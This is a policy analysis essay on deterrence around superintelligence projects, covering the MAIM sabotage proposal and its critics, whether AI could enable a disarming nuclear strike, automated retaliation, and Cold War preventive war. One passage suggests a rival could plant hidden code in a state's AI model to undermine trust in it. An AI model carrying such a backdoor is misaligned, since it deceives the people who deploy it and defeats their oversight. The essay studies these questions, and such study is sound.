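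The retaliation threshold from deterrence theory gives how probable that failure has to be. Suppose the leader values the status quo at 60, dominance at 100, and losing its project to sabotage at 50, since a large investment would be wasted. It holds back only if it thinks its bid for dominance is at least (100 − 60)/(100 − 50) = 80% likely to fail. If failure meant a war worth 0, a 40% chance would be enough. A threat against the project alone must therefore be very reliable to deter the leader.

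A threat to sabotage an ASI project is easier to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation. Retaliation comes after an attack, while sabotage must come before the project succeeds, so it removes a danger the saboteur still faces. But the saboteur must act on a forecast. Hendrycks and Khoja call such sabotage preemption and compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. By the usual definitions, much of it would be preventive instead, because the danger might still be some way off.

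In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND analyst Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. In his view, nuclear peace rested on neither side being able to get away with a first strike, while MAIM makes a policy of constantly threatening one. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM never depended on the nuclear analogy and shouldn't have to meet the same conditions.

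For the threat of sabotage to deter an AI project, rivals must be able to see each other's progress and know roughly what would provoke an attack. Sabotage must work and have lasting effects, and the conflict must not spread. A state that holds back must also end up better off than one that races.

### Seeing a rival's progress

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two ways a government could misread its rival. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistake this for a race to ASI, and recommend sabotage. Or they might miss a new kind of model design and do nothing until China had won.

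Counting chips and data centres misses progress in algorithms. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025 after spending much less than American developers had spent on comparable systems, and it credited better algorithms for part of the saving. Senior American officials said they were surprised. The AI Frontiers essay adds that breakthroughs may come too quickly for spies to report them, and that several laboratories working at many sites are hard to watch. A state also has reason to spread false information that makes it look further behind. Spying to check on a project is also hard to tell from an attempt to copy it.

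Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage gives a state the leverage to demand them. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that this is circular. A state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't detect, so it needs inspections before it can make the threat that is supposed to secure them. To avoid this problem, it would have to threaten targets it can already see, such as ordinary AI services or assets unrelated to AI.

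Even good intelligence could often mislead, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one in twenty suspicious build-ups is a real bid for dominance, and analysts raise the alarm over 90% of real bids and 10% of harmless build-ups. Only about 32% of their alarms would be correct, so a state that attacked after every alarm would hit a harmless project about two times out of three.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce ASI, which is long enough to notice and respond, and that security at most laboratories is remarkably lax. They also argue that poor visibility would make any race to ASI dangerous, with or without MAIM. The point about visibility is a reasonable defence of their proposals for inspection, but it doesn't make the threat of sabotage any more accurate.

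Seeing a project is also easier than judging what it will lead to. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks China could follow American technical work closely, because American laboratories probably can't keep it out. But he notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. They might know accurately what the American project is doing and still not see it as a threat.

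### Drawing a red line

Hendrycks and colleagues give recursion as an example of a red line. Hendrycks describes it as thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that this red line leaves almost no margin for error, because a state could move very quickly from automated software development, which others would accept, to a cyberweapon able to disable a nuclear arsenal.

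A state could also approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. Automation of AI research will probably increase gradually, with each model speeding up researchers a little more than the last. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of a feedback loop may already be visible, given how much AI engineering now relies on coding agents. A state also can't easily develop the harmless skills without the dangerous ones, because a model that programs better will usually also be better at AI research.

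In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Nobody has said exactly what would cause NATO to shoot one down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO never would. Small acts of sabotage could also show the leader what its rival will not tolerate. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work.

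Their examples help less than they seem to. A government knows when its power grid has failed or a foreign jet has crossed its border, even if it hasn't decided in advance how to respond. There may be no event that easy to recognize on the way to ASI. A state can send a message through a small act of sabotage only if the victim notices it and understands why it happened.

MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Both are easier to monitor, and states would have more time to respond to a violation. But they would have to forgo or delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

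### Damage that lasts

Sabotage may only slow a project down. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and return to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. A MIRI essay also describes tabletop exercises in which players represented the American and Chinese governments. They often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides carried on more slowly. The essay's author had never seen sabotage stop AI development in one of these exercises, though he had seen only a limited number.

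Mazarr says that neither country could physically attack hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add that algorithms and chips would keep improving even if no one could operate a giant data centre. A state could eventually surpass today's most advanced AI with smaller, more scattered computers, so they expect deterrence to buy time at best.

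Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise that AI projects are currently exposed. Frontier AI needs hardware worth billions of dollars, housed in buildings so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. A powerful state could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting the buildings and the chip supply would take time and money that the leader would rather spend on racing. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to last only until states have built something easier to verify, so the objection that it is temporary does not greatly weaken their case.

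A saboteur may not need to destroy anything. Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden code in an American model, or just claim to have done so. If the United States no longer trusted its own AI with military tasks, it would have trouble turning a technical lead into dominance.

How much a delay matters depends on whether the rival can use it to catch up. If China could catch up during a six-month pause, sabotage might be enough to prevent American dominance. Otherwise, the United States would lose six months and still win. In the earlier example, deterrence required the bid to be at least 80% likely to fail. If sabotage were 90% likely but stopped the project only half the time, the chance of failure would be 45%, which is far too low.

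States can also make sabotage harder. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to ride out an attack, so that a rival has less to gain from one. Mazarr favours resilience for the same reason. Supporters of MAIM, however, want projects to stay vulnerable. Delaney takes no side on this, but says that a government that prefers MAIM to an American race should build data centres in remote places and not give them the highest level of cybersecurity.

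### Keeping the conflict small

Hardening a project against cyberattack could make an attempt to stop it more violent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if hackers and saboteurs can no longer get in, a state can stop the project only with missiles. It might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training an advanced system there.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that sabotage has a more basic weakness, since the leader can deter the saboteur. The American government's 2018 review of its nuclear policy suggested that a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might bring a nuclear response. A Chinese government that took this seriously might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. A missile attack would be riskier still because, according to Delaney, China does not seem able to hit the United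 States with its long-range missiles in a way that Washington would recognise as non-nuclear.

Whether China would take the risk depends on what it expects if it does nothing. Suppose sabotage either works, preserving a status quo worth 60 to China, or leads to a war worth 0. If China thinks it can catch up anyway, doing nothing might be worth 50, and it should attempt sabotage only if the chance of war is below 17%. If it expects the United States to dominate it, doing nothing might be worth 30, and it should accept a risk of up to 50%. The threat of sabotage is therefore most credible when China most fears domination, which is also when it would accept the greatest risk of war.

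Hendrycks and Khoja say that an ASI race would create these dangers anyway, and that an agreed ladder of responses makes them easier to manage than an attack without warning would. They expect governments to change their minds about what is acceptable, much as happened with nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that racing also increases the risk of nuclear war, but say they cannot determine whether deterrence or racing is worse.

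### A reason to hold back

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state loses about as much by stopping its own AI project as by having a rival destroy it. If so, the state might as well continue the project and risk sabotage.

The threshold formula gives the same result. If a sabotaged leader ends up with 60, the same as it would have had by holding back, the bid must have a 100% chance of failing before restraint is equally good. Sabotage that also did wider damage and left the leader with 20 would lower the threshold to 50%. Strategists distinguish between denial, which makes an action likely to fail, and punishment, which makes the actor regret it even if it succeeds. MIRI concludes that MAIM would probably need punishment to deter a state seeking dominance, and that punishment carries a greater risk of escalation.

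Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a racing state would face growing problems well before anyone destroyed its project. It would have to pay for protection, and its refusal to negotiate would confirm its hostile intentions and justify stronger measures. If it raced anyway, its rivals could slow it down and steer it away from the most dangerous methods by attacking those first. This is a good argument that sabotage might be useful, but a weaker argument that the threat of it would deter a state from racing, because it relies partly on the stronger measures that worry the critics.

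MIRI's essay also describes a situation very close to the estimate case, in which a cautious government might not bid for ASI even if the expected value favoured trying, because it dreaded losing a huge investment or starting a war. In the example, a bid with a 70% chance of failure is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 50 = 65, more than the status quo's 60, but such a government might still decline. The essay warns that the same uncertainty could instead lead frightened leaders to race or attack.

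A state that sabotages a rival's AI projects can give the rival more reason for restraint by limiting its own AI development. Delaney thinks that Washington would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, but that a China frightened enough to attack might also agree to limit its own development. Assurances from the country in the lead are harder to believe. An ASI built to refuse to help subdue other countries would also have to block any attempt to build one without that safeguard, and Delaney doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit on itself.

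Mazarr would start by having both countries formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. He admits that there is too little trust for such promises to be enough, but sees them as a basis for further steps. He also thinks ASI will arrive unevenly and through many small advances, so neither side would face a single moment when it had to strike or submit. If he is right, MAIM is less necessary, and a threat to start a war over ambiguous evidence becomes much harder to justify.

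### Who gets the blame

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on being able to identify an attacker. Sabotage ruins a project even if nobody knows who did it, so the risk of anonymous sabotage can still discourage racing. Anonymity may even make the threat more credible, since the saboteur has less reason to fear retaliation.

But the victim still has to decide whom to punish. Wildeford and Delaney point out that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020), by Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, analyses a game in which several possible attackers face a defender who can't be sure which of them struck. A suspect is deterred to the extent that attacking raises its chance of being punished, so one that expects to be blamed anyway has less reason to hold back.

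Suppose that China would gain 20 from sabotaging an American project and lose 100 if the United States retaliated, and that Russia will attack the project in any case. If the United States would punish China 10% of the time when China stayed out and 60% of the time when it joined in, joining would add 50 to China's expected loss, so China would stay out. If the United States were so suspicious that it would punish China 50% of the time even when China stayed out, joining would add only 10, which is less than China would gain, so China would join.

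The Russian part of this example is plausible. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia can't compete by building its own. American suspicion of China would also make it safer for Russia to attack. Difficulty identifying the attacker may therefore strengthen the threat against a state racing to build AI, but it also makes a small conflict harder to contain and could lead the victim to retaliate against an innocent country.

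### Delaney's 25%

In December 2025, Delaney split MAIM into three claims and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the United States is the leader. He gave a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops ASI. If so, he gave a 60% chance that China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens too, he gave a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these estimates imply about a 25% chance that all three claims hold.

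His figures also imply probabilities for the other outcomes, which he does not list.

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it but does not cause a six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

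By Delaney's numbers, there is a 40% chance that the United States refuses to give way even if China successfully sabotages American AI. The 25% is also not quite the probability that deterrence works, because his second claim would be false if the threat were so effective that the United States never raced and China never attacked. Delaney recognises that Washington might choose not to race, at least visibly, if it expected to have to back down, but his multiplication leaves this possibility out.

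Delaney describes the three claims as largely independent. Their probabilities can be multiplied even if they aren't, as long as each later figure assumes the earlier claims are true, but it is easy to estimate each one separately by mistake. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, both governments take ASI very seriously and the three chances are 90%, 80% and 80%. In the other, they are 50%, 40% and 40%. The averages are still 70%, 60% and 60%, which multiply to 25%, but all three claims hold 33% of the time because whatever makes one true tends to make the others true. Small changes in the estimates also matter. Raising each of Delaney's figures by ten percentage points gives 39%, and lowering each by ten gives 15%.

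Nobody can check these numbers against past cases, because there are none. The critics' agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because their work is connected. Delaney co-wrote one of the critiques, which by its own account draws partly on the commentary by Rehman, Mazarr and others, and the MIRI essay takes much of its framework from an earlier work by Mazarr. On the other side, Hendrycks is defending his own proposal in a publication that he edits and his organisation funds, although it also ran the essay on observability. Specialists can find a gap in an argument without data, as MIRI did with the circular demand for inspections, but they have much less to go on when they estimate how a frightened government would behave.

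### When leaders might attack instead

If the threat of sabotage fails to deter, a rival that sees its position slipping may consider war. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that affect this decision and applies them to AGI. It covers two motives for attacking, to secure the advantages of AGI for oneself and to deny them to a rival. According to the newsletter Import AI's summary, the paper concludes that the race does make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI.

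Leaders' beliefs therefore matter as much as the technology's capabilities. In the example above, China would run a 17% risk of war if it expected to catch up and a 50% risk if it expected to be dominated, even if the American project were the same. MAIM depends on the same fear of domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that it works only if governments already accept its premises, since a leader who doesn't think a rival is afraid has no reason to expect sabotage. Convincing governments that ASI would be decisive could make them more careful about racing, but it would also give the side that is behind a stronger reason to attack.

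Mazarr sees little sign so far that either government thinks this way. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which using AI across the economy matters as much as having the best model.

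## Expert assessments: would advanced AI make a nuclear first strike winnable?

Whether the first state to build ASI could dominate all others depends partly on whether it could disarm a nuclear-armed rival. If the rival could still destroy some of the leading state's cities, even a huge technical lead would have limits. North Korea's economy is tiny beside that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Defection here means a disarming strike, in which the side with better AI tries to destroy or disable the other's nuclear forces before the other can retaliate.

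Specialists disagree about whether AI could make a nuclear first strike winnable. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that they expect deterrence to survive. Fearon expects the same in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the research centre Perry World House. Pimpale, an AI policy researcher, argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that a disarming strike could become realistic by the mid-2030s. Pimpale makes the technical case at greater length in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, but the two works count as one opinion because they share an author. Much of the relevant information is classified, which limits how far anyone can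 settle the question in public.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest targets. An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean for vessels built to be silent. Seawater blocks radar, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Winter-Levy notes that nuclear submarines have so much trouble detecting each other that they sometimes collide.

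AI might help find submarines by combining faint signals that mean little separately. The signals could come from sonar, from instruments that sense how a steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and from satellite radar that can sometimes pick up a submarine's wake. Pimpale also suggests using satellites that fire pulses of light into the sea, which he says can detect a submarine up to 200 metres down in clear weather. Satellites would detect each submarine only briefly, so underwater drones would have to follow it from then on.

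Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, doubts that drones could track missile submarines, because they carry little power, communicate poorly underwater, and would be needed in enormous numbers. The defender can also jam sensors, play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers, or keep its submarines close to home, where it can protect them. Fearon mentions a suggestion that states could even put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, but adds that the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the 1960s to 1980s, because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow straits to reach the open ocean.

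Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, which can hide in tunnels or under bridges and netting. AI is better suited to finding these trucks. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China shows its launchers in parades, which provide pictures for training software. Even a rough location helps the attacker, who needs fewer warheads to destroy everything in a smaller area.

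The countermeasures are cheap. Crews can cover roads with netting, build decoy trucks or drive faster. Moving at night or under cloud hides the trucks from cameras, though not from radar. In a war, the defender could also shoot down satellites. Horowitz points out that even after finding a truck, the attacker must send its location to a weapon, which may arrive after the truck has left.

Pimpale avoids much of this difficulty by assuming a surprise attack in peacetime. At such times, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in known garrisons and most of their submarines in port, so the attacker has to find only the few submarines at sea. A rival that feared an attack could send its forces out, making the search much harder. A surprise attack is therefore most likely to work against a state that has no particular reason to expect one.

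### Destroying everything before it launches

Missile silos are easy to find but hard to destroy without a nearly direct hit. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and either Russia or China, so the defender might launch on warning, meaning it would fire its own missiles before the attacking warheads landed.

An attacker could leave less time for a response by firing missiles from submarines near the defender's coast, on low trajectories that reach even inland targets in about ten minutes. Pimpale thinks leaders would need more than 15 minutes to assess the attack and order a response. He considers speed the requirement that depends least on AI, since the missiles already exist. The attack would still have to be enormous. In a scenario that Keir Lieber and Daryl Press published in 2006, the United States needed 2,890 warheads to destroy 799 targets in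 Russia.

The defender can respond by deciding faster whether to launch. Russia's 2024 nuclear policy allows a launch once there is reliable information that a massive attack has begun, and a Chinese military document describes a similar option. Both options make a successful surprise attack less likely but leave less time to recognise a false alarm.

### Cutting off the order to retaliate

An attacker that missed some weapons might still prevent their use by disabling nuclear command and control, the network that detects attacks and carries orders. The American network has more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. Some of the world's command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them, and AI can do little to change that.

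Cyberattack is a more plausible route. The Federation of American Scientists' *2026 on the precipice* (2026) describes an American command network moving from analogue to digital technology, and digital systems give hackers more to attack. Pimpale thinks AI is unlikely to take over a rival's warning system outright but could find software flaws that would let an attacker delay or confuse it. A short delay could give other weapons time to arrive.

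States can disconnect critical systems from outside networks, run several networks on different software, and print codes on paper. An attacker would probably need to stay inside the network for a long time, and a defender who discovered the intruder might think a nuclear attack had begun. Fearon adds that a cyberattack on communications would disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

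Even permanently cutting off communications with submarines might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The letter may contain orders to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

### Intercepting what survives

Missile defence has to track warheads moving at about 20 times the speed of sound, distinguish them from decoys and hit them, all within half an hour. According to Pimpale, the current American system has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. If the United States fired four at each incoming warhead, and each interceptor hit or missed independently of the others, it would stop each warhead about 96% of the time. But it would have enough interceptors for only eleven warheads, and there would be a 37% chance that at least one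 of those got through.

AI could help missile defenders identify decoys, predict trajectories and design cheaper interceptors. Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. According to Winter-Levy, the United States has discussed spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. A rival can also stage deceptive missile tests to feed the software misleading data, or fire missiles that change direction in flight.

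Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel thousands of miles by itself. Fearon suggests that a desperate state might smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities, much as criminals smuggle drugs.

### A leader willing to order it

The last requirement is political. Older nuclear weapons were so inaccurate that they needed huge explosions to be sure of destroying a silo, and the fallout from a disarming strike would have killed millions. Pimpale thinks more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads and reduce the toll to tens of thousands, a number he says states have accepted in other wars.

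That estimate assumes the strike works. Winter-Levy says leaders are also restrained by things such as ethical and international norms, public opinion and the wish not to be seen as the aggressor. He also describes a long dispute over how much retaliation a leader might accept. Most academic theorists of mutual assured destruction think it makes little difference if a strike destroys 90% of the rival's weapons, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the attacker. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, see a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. A leader who shared their view would need less from AI to consider a first strike winnable.

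### Whether the attacker can stay ahead

Pimpale's argument depends on the relative cost of missiles and interceptors. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. A rival can then defeat any missile shield by building more missiles. If AI reduced the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the state with the shield would have the advantage.

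He supports this with the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28–48% of their spending, and administration and sales 21–22%. If AI made all of that work free, 31–51% of the costs would remain, so rockets would become only two to three times cheaper. To make them ten times cheaper, AI would also have to cut the remaining costs, which include materials, welding and assembly, by roughly 70–80%. Pimpale argues that components would get cheaper too. A device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000, although its parts cost a few thousand. Larger savings are therefore possible, but the accounts alone don't support a tenfold reduction.

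The defender can also answer interceptors with decoys instead of missiles. If a decoy costs $10,000 and the attacker has to spend $100,000 to destroy it, the defender has the advantage again. Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress that many countermeasures need no advanced AI. Pimpale replies that the attacker's AI would find ways around countermeasures faster than the defender could invent them, and estimates that a state with a large enough lead would need two to five years to achieve a disarming capability.

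Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) goes further than the other sceptics. As Fearon summarises it, Geist uses results from theoretical computer science to argue that combining sensor data well enough for a disarming strike may be impossible for any computer, however advanced. He also expects AI to improve deception, so better surveillance would face better decoys. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far about computation. Computer science results of this kind usually concern exact answers to the hardest versions of a problem, and an attacker might manage with approximate ones. Fearon's own objection is simpler and harder to answer. No AI can recover information its sensors never collected, or predict a coin toss that a general makes in private, and launcher crews could choose their next hiding place by coin toss.

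Fearon and Winter-Levy both draw on Geist, so their agreement isn't fully independent. Both also allow for exceptions. Winter-Levy says there could be dangerous periods if AI advanced faster than a rival could adapt. Thousands of satellites and interceptors would be visible and give the rival some warning, though Pimpale suggests an attacker might disguise orbiting weapons as a data centre. Better software for analysing existing intelligence would be much harder to notice.

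### Betting the country on an untested strike

Lalwani asks listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system has located every Chinese nuclear weapon. The president would have to decide whether to believe it and whether to risk the country on it. Nobody could rehearse the full attack. The attacker couldn't even test its malware on the real command network, because the target might mistake the test for the start of a war.

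Fearon contrasts a disarming strike with air traffic control, which is also very complex but operates every day, so its managers can learn from mistakes. A disarming strike would combine thousands of uncertain steps and happen only once. An AI could simulate it, but only by making assumptions about equipment, people and countermeasures that it couldn't check. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, no current model or simulation can capture the whole command system in a real crisis.

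To have a good chance of destroying a large arsenal completely, an attacker must be almost certain of destroying each warhead. Suppose a rival has 200 warheads and the strike destroys each with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others. Two survive on average, and the chance that none does is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. For a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a probability of about 0.9995 for each.

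But failures wouldn't be independent. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, and these would survive or be destroyed together. A single flaw, such as a type of decoy that the software can't recognise, could also make many attacks fail at once. The table compares four cases with the same average number of survivors.

| How failures occur | Average survivors | Chance that none survives | If some survive |
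|---|---|---|---|
| 200 warheads, each independently destroyed with probability 0.99 | 2 | 13% | Usually 1 to 4 |
| Ten submarines with 20 warheads each, each submarine destroyed with probability 0.99 | 2 | 90% | Usually 20 |
| One submarine with all 200 warheads, destroyed with probability 0.99 | 2 | 99% | 200 |
| A 10% chance of a hidden flaw that lowers the probability for every warhead from 0.999 to 0.909 | 2 | 74% | Usually 1, or about 18 with the flaw |

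Correlation therefore makes a perfect strike more likely and a failed one worse. It can also weaken deterrence. With the payoffs used earlier, the attacker holds back if the chance of retaliation is above 40%. If any surviving weapon means retaliation, that chance is 87% in the first row but only 10% with ten submarines, which is too low to deter an attack.

In the second case, restraint depends on how bad retaliation would be and how far the leader trusts the figure of 0.99. If twenty surviving warheads made the war worth −300 instead of 0, the threshold would fall to 10%, about equal to the risk of retaliation. If the true probability of destroying each submarine were 0.95, the chance of retaliation would be 40%, enough to cancel the expected gain even with the original payoffs. Tracking submarines in peacetime could provide some evidence about which figure was right, but not about how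 the system would perform against jamming and decoys the rival was saving for a war.

Missile defence could make up for some failures. If it had an independent 90% chance of stopping each surviving warhead, the chance that none landed would rise from 13% to 82% in the first row. That is why Pimpale regards missile defence as essential to the plan. It would help less against a submarine that escaped with all its missiles, because a large salvo could overwhelm the defences.

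Fearon guesses that a leader would be unlikely to calmly plan a nuclear first strike, even with better odds than today's. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. AI might slightly reduce that danger if both sides were good at cyberattack, since neither could be sure that its own weapons would work.

### Automated retaliation

A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike can arrange for retaliation without them. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, for this purpose. Accounts differ on how automatic it was. Winter-Levy describes it as designed to trigger retaliation automatically. Horowitz says that, in most accounts, it would first try to contact the General Staff and, if nobody answered, pass launch authority to local commanders. Pimpale says officers in a bunker would have made the final decision, and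 cites a retired Soviet general who recalled that planners had considered full automation but thought the risk of accidental war too great.

An automated retaliation system makes a threat more credible because killing the leaders no longer prevents retaliation. If the system is fully automatic, no survivor can decide against retaliating either. But it would respond just as reliably to a false alarm. In 1983, a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, judged the alarm to be a malfunction and reported it as one.

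Suppose that a warning system has a 10% chance each year of producing a convincing false alarm, and that an officer catches 95% of them. The chance of an accidental launch within 20 years is then about 10%, compared with about 88% without the officer. Better software would produce fewer false alarms, but developers would have to train it on simulated attacks because there are so few real ones.

Keeping an officer in place doesn't guarantee good judgment, because a future officer in Petrov's position might trust a false alarm. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events that the aid hadn't flagged, and followed its bad advice even when completely reliable instruments contradicted it.

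### Why confidence in retaliation matters

Horowitz expects states to take fewer dangerous risks with AI when they are more confident that their forces could survive a first strike. The retaliation threshold helps explain why. Suppose a rival is deterred only if it sees at least a 40% chance of retaliation. If it already sees a 70% chance, automation that raises this to 95% would add little deterrence against a deliberate attack. If it sees only a 30% chance, automation could raise this above the threshold, and the state might accept the added risk of accidents.

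Horowitz thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan may therefore find automation more tempting than the United States does. Autocrats may also want it because they worry that their own officers would disobey an order to launch. He says there is too little evidence yet to test these predictions. He also sees possible benefits. An AI that recognised missile launches sooner could give leaders more time to think, and armed forces generally want weapons they can control.

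Trust in AI may also change over time. Horowitz describes an early period when people trust the technology too much, a second when they trust it too little, and a third when experience helps their trust better match how well it works. The first period is the most dangerous because officers may rely on untested warning software and leaders may overestimate what their surveillance can find.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz favours wider such agreements, but recognises that states with vulnerable forces may be the least willing to sign. An AI breakthrough that made submarines easier to find could therefore make automated retaliation more attractive to the state that owns them.

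### Fearing a capability before it exists

A state can feel threatened even if its rival has no working capability to disarm it. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do. In the same volume, Miles Brundage warns that a state may feel compelled to attack if it thinks a rival is close to neutralising its deterrent.

Suppose a state values the status quo at 60, but thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival will learn to disarm it, which would leave it with 10. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 10 = 45. The state's critical risk falls from 33% to 20%, using the earlier values of 30 for attacking a peaceful rival, 0 if both attack and −60 for suffering the first blow. If it thinks the chance that its rival will learn to disarm it is above 60%, attacking becomes better even if it does not fear an immediate strike.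 These results depend only on the state's beliefs, so they would be the same if disarming it turned out to be impossible.

A state that fears being disarmed has better options than attacking. If more submarines and decoys reduced the chance of being disarmed from 30% to 5%, waiting would again be worth 57.5. But Winter-Levy notes that some protective measures make accidents more likely, such as driving launchers faster, communicating with forces less often and giving lower-ranking officers authority to fire. Pimpale expects threatened states to build more weapons, rely more on launch on warning, and target their rivals' satellites and AI industry. Kimball (2026) reports in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are already upgrading their arsenals to close what they see as gaps in deterrence. These upgrades may not be a response to AI.

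The state with better AI may struggle to calm these fears, even if it doesn't plan to attack. It can't easily prove that it hasn't made a secret breakthrough in analysing intelligence, and revealing its methods would help its rival evade them. Treaties could limit interceptors and satellites, which are easier to count. Pimpale thinks the leader would have little reason to accept such limits, but that if it did, it could make its promise more believable by placing some of its military technology in escrow, to be released to the rival if it cheated. The rival would still have to detect the cheating, which would become harder as the gap in AI widened.

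## The historical record of attacks made and attacks forgone

No government has yet had to decide whether to attack a rival that was close to building ASI. Several have faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons, in which they could risk war by attacking or let a rival grow stronger by waiting. Defection here means a preventive attack, either on the rival's armed forces or on the sites where it was building its first bomb. For some of these cases, historians have found documents that show what leaders expected to gain, what retaliation they feared and what harm they expected from waiting.

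### The American lead, 1945–1954

The United States was the only nuclear power until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, and stayed well ahead for several years afterwards. Its leaders knew this lead would shrink. *Historical Trends on Preemption* sets out an argument associated with Bertrand Russell, Winston Churchill and others that Stalin's Soviet Union warranted preventive war, just as Hitler's Germany had, and that the war should come while the American monopoly lasted. Gentile describes preventive war as a widespread idea in the United States after 1945. The leaders who favoured it often spoke cryptically because it clashed with a strong national ideal of never striking first.

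That makes it hard to know how many did. The historian Marc Trachtenberg studied American strategy from 1949 to 1954 in his essay "A Wasting Asset" and returned to preventive war in a later book. Jervis, Betts and colleagues (2012), in *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1*, discuss his claim that the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger during the Cold War than many scholars had realised. Betts notes that the research changed Trachtenberg's own mind. But two of the three reviewers questioned whether enough documents were available to support many of his arguments. Jervis also distrusts accounts that attribute a consistent strategy to leaders who often improvise under pressure.

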